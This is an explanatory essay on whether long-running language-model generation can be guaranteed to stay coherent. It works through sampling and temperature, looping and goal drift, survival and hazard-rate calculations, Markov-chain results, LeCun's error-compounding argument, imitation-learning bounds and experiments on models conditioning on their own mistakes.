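# Can long-running text generation by language models be guaranteed to stay coherent?

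## What a guarantee of long-run coherence would have to state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. A program adds the predicted token to the text, and the model then predicts another token from the longer text. Repeating this process is autoregressive generation. Each later prediction is therefore based partly on the model's own earlier output, including any mistakes.

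This feedback rarely causes problems in a short answer, but it has many more chances to do so when a software agent works overnight or a program writes a proof thousands of lines long. People who rely on such runs would like a guarantee that the text will stay coherent to the end. Whether anyone can give one depends heavily on what it would guarantee, and many disagreements on the subject come from leaving that vague.

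### From scores to text

The text a model conditions on at a given step is its context. From the context the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the rest of the step in one line: divide the logits by a temperature T, turn them into probabilities, draw a token, append it. The conversion is the softmax function:

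P(token j) = e^(zⱼ/T) / (sum of e^(zₖ/T) over all tokens k)

where zⱼ is the logit of token j. Take the context "The cat sat on the" and a vocabulary of just four tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, then top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 86.7% | 66.2% | 48.6% | 73.1% |
| floor | 3 | 11.7% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 26.9% |
| roof | 2 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 17.9% | 0 |
| equation | −1 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0 |

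A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the others. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

The last column shows truncation sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) defines top-p as keeping a token only if the probabilities of all more probable tokens add up to less than a threshold. Here "mat" and "floor" together reach 90.6%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes "roof", and the two remaining tokens share the discarded probability. Two other truncation methods are top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and min-p, which keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Commercial systems can use higher top-p thresholds. Anthropic's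 *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical for its Claude models. In the example, "equation" is discarded at 0.99 but kept at 0.999.

A real model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in. One can treat the context as a sliding window that drops the oldest token whenever a new one arrives, or as growing without limit. The choice changes what one can prove about endless runs.

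### Ways for a long run to go wrong

Generation breaks down when it enters a state in which the output no longer serves its purpose. The best-known form of breakdown is looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears at least 20 times. By that measure, the small reasoning model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model.

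At high temperatures, the text stops repeating but becomes incoherent. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, Farid found coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures between repetition and incoherence, and for some prompts found no such range.

A run can also stay fluent but stray from its task. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and measures it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents did better, keeping to their goal under direct pressure, but they often drifted when their context contained the transcript of a weaker agent that had drifted.

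Later steps can also build on an early error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Using larger models did not solve the problem, but "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected.

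Finally, a run may fail to stop. Chen and Wang describe open models that repeat a line until the token budget runs out, even inside structured data. This can also happen without verbatim repetition. Farid reports that the small model Qwen3-0.6B, when run below its recommended temperature, keeps rethinking one step of a school mathematics problem until its budget runs out.

### What the promise has to pin down

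A usable guarantee has four parts, the first of which is the property it guarantees. "Coherent" is too loose for a proof or a test, so it has to be replaced with a checkable property, which always covers less. For example, in one transcript that Pipis and colleagues examined, the model first kept re-deriving the same fact and only later collapsed into repeating a single sentence. A guarantee against 30-gram loops might not cover the first phase. Similarly, a sampler that admits only grammatical output guarantees well-formed records, as Chen and Wang point out, but the model can still write the same valid record forever.

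The guarantee must also state the horizon, the number of steps over which the property must hold. It must define a step, which might be a token, a turn of conversation or a line of a proof, because an error rate means little without that definition. It also matters whether one slip counts as failure, so Sinha and colleagues use two scores. Step accuracy measures whether each update is correct given the previous state, even if that state is wrong. Task accuracy requires a run with no mistakes.

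A guarantee would have to state, third, its assumptions and, fourth, what it covers: the model, the sampler, the whole system, or only the output that reaches the user. Two incidents show why the fourth part matters. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to produce word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to low-level code that computed wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors. Anthropic had similar problems in August and September 2025. One misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English reply. A separate compiler bug could exclude the most likely token from consideration. A theorem about the model as a mathematical function would have remained true during both incidents, but it would not have ensured that users received coherent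 output.

Most long-running models also work inside a harness, the program that decides what goes into the context, runs tools and feeds back the results. A claim about recovery is therefore incomplete until it specifies the system that recovers, as the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) rightly argues. The paper also attributes error recovery and long-horizon coherence to the harness rather than the model, because the model receives only what the harness gives it. That seems too strong, since the thinking models in the running-sum experiment recovered from a corrupted record without a special harness.

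Guarantees also differ in how well they are supported. The weakest support is measured reliability, a failure rate observed in tests that applies only to the conditions tested. A statistical bound is stronger: it gives an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated level of confidence if new cases resemble the tested ones.

In Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records and wrote a running count beside each. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. The measured failure rate per run is therefore zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.17, because a system that fails in one run out of six would still occasionally produce 20 clean runs. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million clean runs. Even then, the estimate would apply only to runs that resemble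 those tested. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the same count failed in all 20 runs.

The strongest grade of guarantee is a conditional theorem, a proved statement that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. It can cover cases nobody has tested and runs too long for anyone to carry out. Its weakness is that the assumptions may not hold in practice. For instance, where Farid marks a correspondence between physics and language models as proved, the proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, and somebody still has to show that the real system fits that model.

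### Rare and never

Let pᵢ be the probability that a run breaks down at step i, given that it came through every earlier step. Statisticians call this the hazard. The chance of surviving n steps is

S(n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The product follows from the chain rule of probability and doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each pᵢ is already conditional on the text having stayed coherent so far. The long-run probability of coherence depends on how the pᵢ behave as i grows.

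Suppose first that they stay constant at one in a million. Then a million steps survive with probability 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. Ten million steps survive about once in 22,000 tries, and an endless run fails with certainty. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to get the longest task a system can finish with a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) divided by the logarithm of the per-step accuracy. At one error in a million steps, a 50% success rate allows about 693,000 steps and a 99% success rate only about 10,000. A thousandfold improvement in p stretches all these horizons a thousandfold, and the endless run still fails. (The familiar claim that errors in generated text must compound until the text is worthless takes something like this constant case as its premise.)

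If the hazard instead falls as the run goes on, with pᵢ = 0.001/i², the first step has a one in a thousand chance of breakdown, a thousand times higher than before. Yet the hazards over infinitely many steps add up to only 0.00164, and the infinite product is 0.9984, so the run has a 99.8% chance of never breaking down.

If every pᵢ is below 1, a run has a positive probability of surviving forever exactly when the sum of the pᵢ is finite. The inequality 1 − p ≤ e^(−p) gives S(n) ≤ e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), so if the sum grows without limit, S(n) goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onward the remaining hazards total less than one half. The chance of failing at any of those later steps is at most that total, so a run that reaches them survives all of them with probability above one half. The probability of reaching them is also positive, because there are finitely many earlier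 steps and each pᵢ is below 1.

A falling hazard is therefore not enough, because its sum over all steps must also converge. With pᵢ = 0.001/i the sum diverges, so the run eventually fails with probability 1. But the sum grows so slowly that the run survives a million steps with probability 98.6%, and its chance of survival drops to one half only after about 10^300 steps. The difference between rare failure and no failure can be irrelevant in practice, which is a good reason to ask for a guarantee over a fixed number of steps before asking for one that holds forever.

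Measured hazards can rise or fall over a run. In the ledger task, Serval also scored whether the model recognised records it had seen before, and the hazard for that component rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the run to 0.011 in the second. On longer and more varied work, the evidence suggests that the hazard falls. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord fitted a constant hazard to agents' results on research-engineering tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a human needs for it. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis that instead fits a Weibull curve, in which the hazard at time t is proportional to t^(k−1). A k of 1 would mean a constant hazard, and a k below 1 means a falling one. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the one for humans is about 0.37.

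The difference is large on long tasks. On tasks ten times as long as those an agent completes half the time, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.1%, a k of 0.6 predicts about 6%, and the human value of k predicts about 20%. For any positive k, though, the accumulated hazard grows like t^k, without limit, so all three curves fall toward zero, including the human one. These figures are also extrapolations, and Ord notes that a rival curve fits the same data slightly better and puts the task length agents complete 99% of the time at twenty times the Weibull figure. A claim about endless runs has to come from a theorem, because no finite set of tests could distinguish a hazard of 0.001/i, whose sum is infinite, from some other hazard that falls just fast enough to have a finite sum.

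### Why sampling alone cannot promise "never"

A finite sum gives a good chance of surviving for ever. Some people want more: breakdown with probability zero. Ordinary sampling can't deliver that, and the reason is already visible in the softmax formula. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. However low the logit of "equation", its probability at any positive temperature is above zero. The same holds at the next step, and the one after, so every finite string of tokens has positive probability, including "equation" ten thousand times over. If any finite piece of text counts as breakdown, an untruncated sampler can produce it. (On actual hardware the tiniest probabilities round to zero, but nobody would want to rest a guarantee on rounding.)

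The conclusion is stronger for a model with a sliding window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a finite vocabulary and a window of K tokens is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. The states are the finitely many possible contents of the window. The model can get from any full window to any other in K steps by writing it out. Each of these transitions has a positive probability, and since there are finitely many of them, there is a smallest probability, ε. The chance of missing a particular window in each of m successive blocks of K steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. An endless run therefore reaches every possible full window with probability 1, whether it contains gibberish or good prose.

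Zekri and colleagues count around 10^9632 possible transitions in the chain for GPT-3. For nearly any particular window, the average wait is a number of steps with thousands of digits. Breakdown could still come much sooner, because a vast number of different windows count as breakdown, and one odd token may be enough to start moving the text towards them. Temperature also matters a great deal. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the chain settled into its long-run behaviour after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 steps at 1, but it had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

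If the context grows for ever, breakdown is no longer certain. There are now infinitely many states and no smallest probability, so the chance of breakdown at each step may shrink fast enough for the sum of these chances to stay finite. The probability of never breaking down is still below 1, since each risky step reduces it, but it can be positive. The same reasoning applies when the run is in a bad state. Chen and Wang prove that, under plain sampling, a loop has a positive chance of lasting for ever exactly when the probabilities of escaping it at each repetition have a finite sum.

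Truncation makes some tokens impossible by setting their probability to zero, but top-p chooses which ones by probability alone. It discards "equation" because the token is unlikely, without testing whether it is bad, and in some contexts the unlikely token is the right one. Lowering the temperature in the example to 0.4 raises "mat" to 91.8%, and applying top-p at 0.9 after that leaves it as the only candidate. If every step of a repetition reaches this state, the loop is locked, so the sampling rule continues it with probability exactly one. A guarantee that text never becomes incoherent has to come from a rule that excludes incoherent continuations rather than unlikely ones.

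### Recovery as the thing to guarantee

A guarantee can also allow failures but require the system to return to sound output afterwards. This property is called resilience. Suppose a system breaks down once in a thousand steps on average and needs ten steps on average to recover. In the long run, it spends about 99% of its steps in a sound state. A system that breaks down a thousand times less often but never recovers will almost certainly have failed for good by its ten-millionth step.

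Computer science has an exact notion of this, called self-stabilisation, which Edsger Dijkstra defined for networks of machines that each see only their neighbours. Dijkstra (1973), in *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilising when it is certain to reach a legitimate state after finitely many steps, whatever state it starts from. The published version, *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974), adds that every possible move from a legitimate state must lead to another legitimate state. Later writers call the first condition convergence and the second closure.

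His example is a ring of machines that must take turns. Each machine holds a number and compares it with its left-hand neighbour's. An ordinary machine may move when the two numbers differ, and it moves by copying its neighbour's number. One special machine may move when the two are equal, and it moves by adding one to its own number, counting round a fixed cycle. The state is legitimate when exactly one machine may move. Suppose three machines count 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on, and start in the illegitimate state 0, 1, 0, with the special machine listed first. All three may move. If the special machine goes first, the state becomes 1, 1, 0, and only the third may move. If the second goes first, it becomes 0, 0, 0, and only the special machine may move. If the third goes first, it becomes 0, 1, 1, and only the second may move. In every case one move makes the state legitimate, and from then on the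 machines take turns round the ring.

No machine ever detects an error. Recovery can take more moves in larger rings. It works because the special machine keeps issuing fresh values, which the others copy until the old, inconsistent ones are gone. Dijkstra found that the problem can't in general be solved with identical machines.

This does not carry over directly to generated text, because an essay or a research project lacks the ring's precise test for legitimacy. Closure also fails, since under untruncated sampling every sound state has some chance of leading to an unsound one. *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) gives a definition that suits a system with continuing faults. The state must stay inside some larger set while faults continue, and return to the legal set once they stop. Sampling noise never stops, so for a language model we would want a bound on the expected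 time to return and a limit on how far things can go wrong in the meantime.

Without a time bound, a guarantee of recovery is too easy to satisfy. An endless run with a sliding window is certain to return to fluent prose, because it eventually reaches every text that fits in the window. But Zekri and colleagues observe that the long-run behaviour of this Markov chain doesn't depend on the prompt. Once the instructions have slid out of the window, the fluent prose could be about anything, so staying on task requires something that carries the task forward.

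A follow-up experiment by Serval shows the difference on a small scale. Partway through the ledger, he altered one of the model's own past answers so that its running count was too high by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and showed no sign of converging on the right one; it was still wrong 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, each new message included a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to the right number every time, typically after one step and never after more than two. The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, so a guarantee of recovery here would have to depend on that program.

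## The argument that errors must compound

The best-known argument against long-run coherence fits on one slide. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He also posted it on social media, and a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the post. Let e be the probability that a generated token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

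(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can make e smaller, LeCun wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". His remedy was to stop making language models autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

If each token has a 1% chance of error (e), a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 tries. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct from 69 tokens to 693, which is still only a few paragraphs.

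LeCun has continued to make this argument. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that the drift is exponential. In slides from September 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he gave the same formula, "assuming independence of errors", and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still sees large language models as essentially a dead end, though that is a broader claim about human-level intelligence.

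In the interview, Fridman asked whether a model might recover from errors because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun answered that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too many to train on, and an unfamiliar one can produce nonsense. This argument is about unusual prompts rather than length, but it still matters for long runs because once a run has gone slightly wrong, the model is continuing an unusual text.

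He would prefer a design that searches for a good answer in an abstract representation and then passes it to "basically an autoregressive decoder" to write out. That decoder also emits one token at a time, so if any token could permanently ruin an answer, the formula would apply to his design too. He therefore has to argue that e would be much lower there.

### What the formula assumes

The chance that a model writes n tokens without an error is the product of its chances of avoiding an error at each step, given that it has made none so far. That product simplifies to (1 − e)^n only if every step has the same chance of error, e, whatever came before it. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong. If the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-token answers have no errors. If the model gets every token wrong on one prompt in a hundred and every token right on the rest, the error rate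 per token is still 1%, but 99% of its answers have no errors, whatever their length.

The other assumption, introduced by the word "exits", is that no run recovers from an error. All possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. If only texts with no mistakes count as correct, a wrong token does leave the correct branches for good, but few users need text without a single mistake. A comment under the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argues that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so errors do not simply accumulate.

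Suppose, then, that a text counts as correct when its final answer is right. A model that writes "17 × 24 = 398" is still in the tree, because it can go on to write "no, 408". Untruncated sampling gives every continuation a positive probability, so if the answer can be any length, no token ever leaves the tree and e is exactly zero. But the model may never write the correction, so the formula no longer measures anything useful. The useful quantities are how often runs go wrong and how often they recover.

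### Bounds from imitation learning

Robotics researchers had already met this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Training a model to predict the next token of human text has the same structure. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the text. The weakness is that the recordings contain only situations that the experts got into, so if a driver never leaves the road, the recordings include no example of how to get back onto it.

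*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound quadratically when a learner imitates an expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is the theorem as restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

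The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learner may be in an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it loses every step of the run, so disagreement adds at most T lost steps. Multiplying these two limits shows that the expected number of added lost steps is at most T²ε. If ε is one in ten thousand, that limit is 1 step in a run of 100, 100 steps in a run of 1,000, and all 10,000 steps in a run of 10,000.

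The theorem doesn't require errors to be independent. But it gives an upper limit on the damage, so it shows that errors may compound, whereas LeCun concluded that they must. The limit is tight in that some problems do produce quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, and their formula for it matches a learner for which each mistake reverses all later predictions until another mistake reverses them back. At an error rate of 0.001, that learner makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1.

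A second theorem in the same paper accounts for recovery from errors. Suppose that after any single wrong action the expert could take over and finish at an extra cost of at most u. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its excess cost is at most uTε, which is linear in T when u is a constant. But ε is now measured in the learner's own situations, which ordinary recordings do not cover. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation that came up, and adds the answers to the training data.

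For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to distrust plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the trouble came from the analysis and the loss function. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and which is the usual loss for language models. For a deterministic expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

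8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate models. The length of the run does not appear. Take a million candidates, a δ of 1%, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. About 15,300 demonstrations then bring the shortfall below one percentage point, whether each is 100 steps long or 100,000.

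The proof compares whole runs. The learner and the expert face identical situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. The logarithmic loss summed over a run is the negative log-probability of the whole run, so minimising it directly limits that chance.

None of this contradicts the formula (1 − e)^n, where e is the error per step and n is the length. If the share of runs containing any error stays below the same bound at every length, e has to fall in inverse proportion to n. LeCun's argument keeps e fixed as n grows. In the setting Foster and colleagues study, e falls because longer demonstrations provide more training signal for the same parameters.

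However, the theorem's assumptions are demanding. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly, the demonstrations must be independent, and neither the total reward nor the complexity of the candidate class can grow with length. The condition on complexity is plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. The theorem also assumes that runs are as long as the demonstrations, so it does not cover longer runs, including endless ones.

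Human writers are not deterministic. When an expert acts partly at random, the imitator's shortfall still does not depend on length if the total reward is bounded, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If reward accumulates at every step, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length. Linear growth is enough when no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant, which again means that the expert can recover from a bad action.

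Experiments by Foster and colleagues show how one of the assumptions can fail. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. They also trained small transformers to close every open bracket in a string in the right order, and in this task the shortfall grew with the length of the string. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings. Ordinary long documents seem more like the bracket task than the walking task, because their later parts must agree with more earlier material.

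When no candidate model matches the expert exactly, next-token training can pick one whose error grows with the length of the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between two distributions over whole texts by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when they are identical. It gives examples of model classes whose best member is within ε² of the expert, but where next-token training, even with unlimited data, picks a member whose distance is of order ε²H for texts of length H, up to a constant ceiling.

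Suppose model A is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000 and wrong at every token on the last, while model B is very slightly wrong at every token on every prompt. Logarithmic loss is summed over tokens, so B can have the lower total, and training then selects B. But B's small errors accumulate over a long text, so nearly all its long outputs go wrong, while A fails on only one prompt in 1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a modified training objective that limits the amplification to roughly a factor of H, and prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can do better in the worst case. An estimator that compares whole sequences reduces the factor to a constant, but it is impractical to compute. For a simplified class of linear models, they show that no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial amplification, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

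These results concern worst cases, and the amplification disappears if the best candidate is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. Nobody knows how large ε is for a frontier model. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning on the models' own output, which exposes them to their own mistakes much as DAgger does with its learner. These bounds cover only pure imitation, so they don't apply to that training. Whether errors compound therefore depends on facts about real models that the theory does not establish.

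### A chain that breaks and recovers

A chain with two states, sound and broken, makes the earlier example of recovery exact. At each step a sound run breaks with probability 0.001, and a broken run recovers with probability 0.1. In the long run, breaks and recoveries must be equally common, so the share of time spent sound times 0.001 equals the share spent broken times 0.1. The sound share is therefore 100/101, or 99.01%. Starting from a sound state, the exact probability of being sound at step t is

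0.9901 + 0.0099 × 0.899^t,

which settles within a few dozen steps. A million steps contain about 990 breakdowns lasting ten steps each on average.

We can now add a third state, "lost", which has no exit. At each step in the broken state, the text has a further 0.0001 chance of becoming lost. The table compares the three calculations.

| Step | Has never broken | Sound now, recovery always possible | Sound now, with a no-exit state |
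|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 99.0% | 0.005% |

LeCun's formula with e = 0.001 correctly gives the column for runs that have never broken, so an endless run of this chain is certain to break at some point. Whether that matters depends on the task. Ten bad steps in every thousand may be tolerable in a long conversation, but one may be enough to spoil a proof that nobody checks or a series of bank transfers.

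The no-exit state brings exponential decay back, at a thousandth of the speed. About one breakdown in 1,001 now ends in permanent loss, and the average run is lost after 1.01 million steps. Faster recovery doesn't prevent breakdowns, but it does delay permanent loss. If the chance of recovery per step rises from 0.1 to 0.2, broken spells are half as long, and the average run lasts almost twice as long before it is lost. For a run with no time limit, though, eventual loss depends only on whether the run can reach a no-exit state. Such a state might be a locked loop, or the situation of an agent that has deleted the only copy of its work.

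In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (May 2026), Miranda proposes testing a chain like this against data. He would pair a model with a strict verifier, such as the program that checks Lean proofs, plot the model's success rate against output length, and see whether the curve fits (1 − e)^n or a two-state chain with recovery. He reports no results yet. If the chain fits better, he argues, LeCun's algebra is correct but describes a system that nobody runs. The important contrast would then be between models with and without a verifier that lets them go back and retry.

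The proposed curve may not settle the question. Success could decline more slowly than (1 − e)^n because runs recover from errors, because the error rate falls as a run goes on, or because the tasks are a mixture of easy ones that almost never fail and hard ones that fail early. Telling these apart would require step-by-step records showing runs that went wrong and then recovered.

### Do only a few tokens matter?

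Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of equal risk at every step. They split a text's n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which local grammar and the surrounding words largely determine. The chance of a correct text is then roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. They suggest that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates and that k grows more slowly than n. Everything then depends on how slowly. The next table sets e_key at 1% and supposes that the model makes no errors at all on the other tokens.

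| How k grows | Correct at 10,000 tokens | Correct at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of n | 0.012% | practically 0 |
| square root of n | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| natural logarithm of n | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| stops at 50 | 60.5% | 60.5% |

The main measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But a fixed 9% is the case in the top row of the table, where the decay is slower than in LeCun's argument but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that k must be effectively bounded because one system compresses its context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. That does not follow, because the remaining 1% still grows with the length of the text.

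A ceiling on k is plausible for some kinds of writing. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, but an agent that runs for months keeps facing new ones. The remaining tokens also matter, because in a very long text e_non must approach zero fast enough that its sum over all steps stays finite.

The model also keeps the assumption that errors are never corrected. According to the paper, a mistake on a key token sends the text toward a different meaning, and later tokens stay consistent with the mistake. The paper acknowledges that the model is a synthesis of other people's findings, and that nobody has yet measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark. The model is a reasonable explanation of why a small error rate averaged over all tokens does not ruin a long text, but it is far from evidence that reliability stops falling.

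### When a model reads its own mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that earlier errors don't affect the chance of a new one. For some models, earlier errors make new ones more likely, as a running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so failures could only come from carrying out the steps.

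They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have made one in only 14% of them. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so LeCun's formula, with e taken from the first few steps, would have been too optimistic for these models.

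The runs with altered records suggest that earlier errors, as well as longer contexts, can cause this. When every earlier answer was right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell when the record contained errors, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

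Simple repairs had mixed success. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their total at every turn helped early on, but the checks used up the context and the later collapse was sharper. Taking a majority vote over several samples helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. That method suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it would not suit a novel.

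The Qwen3 thinking models did not show the effect even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text, and the system also removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers, which would keep mistakes in those answers from affecting later ones.

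Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5 would have made about one fatal error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Since each step can take several tokens of reasoning, the rate per token was probably lower. These models date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues say that further training might change the results.

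Feedback from thinking models' own output made no difference in this task, which weakens the claim that such feedback must make matters worse. The result does not extend to every kind of record, since the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* picked up drift from another agent's transcript. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures of agents on more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, along with 33% in a shopping task and 48% in a simulated household. They warn that these judgments are subjective, because it is often unclear in realistic tasks whether a step was correct.

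### A theorem that keeps the pessimistic conclusion

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) gives a more general proof of LeCun's conclusion. It compares a model's output with a reference answer of the same length, using some measure of distance between texts. The measure might count failed tests for a program or differences in meaning for prose. An output is acceptable if its distance from the reference is within a tolerance η.

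Majumdar assumes that, as long as the output is still within tolerance, each new token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most

e^(−εL),

where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than LeCun's error rate. With ε at 0.001, the ceiling is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. Smaller deviations make things worse. They use up part of the tolerance without exceeding it, and if their accumulated effect on later error rates reaches D, the chance that a run is both acceptable and that far adrift is at most e^(−εL−D).

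This bound requires a minimum error rate at every step, but the errors need not be independent. The key assumption, which Majumdar calls monotonicity, is that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. An output that has gone out of tolerance can therefore never return, so it is acceptable at the end only if it was acceptable at every step, and the survival product bounds the probability of that. In the two-state chain, monotonicity amounts to setting the probability of recovery to zero.

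Many sensible measures of distance violate monotonicity. If the distance depends on the final answer, it drops to zero when a model that wrote "398" corrects itself to "408". Majumdar partly anticipates this by saying that, for a measure based on meaning, drift begins only when the text has committed to a meaning from which the target "cannot be recovered". On that reading, monotonicity holds almost by definition. The argument then depends on showing a minimum error rate, meaning that every token, however late in the text, carries at least a fixed risk of an irreversible mistake. Majumdar assumes this minimum and ties it to ambiguity in the task, but a fully specified calculation may not have one.

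Two good novels written from the same prompt would differ in plot and in most of their sentences, so each would fail many measures that use the other as the only reference. In open-ended work like this, a model can have a high chance of writing a good novel even if its chance of matching a particular one is low.

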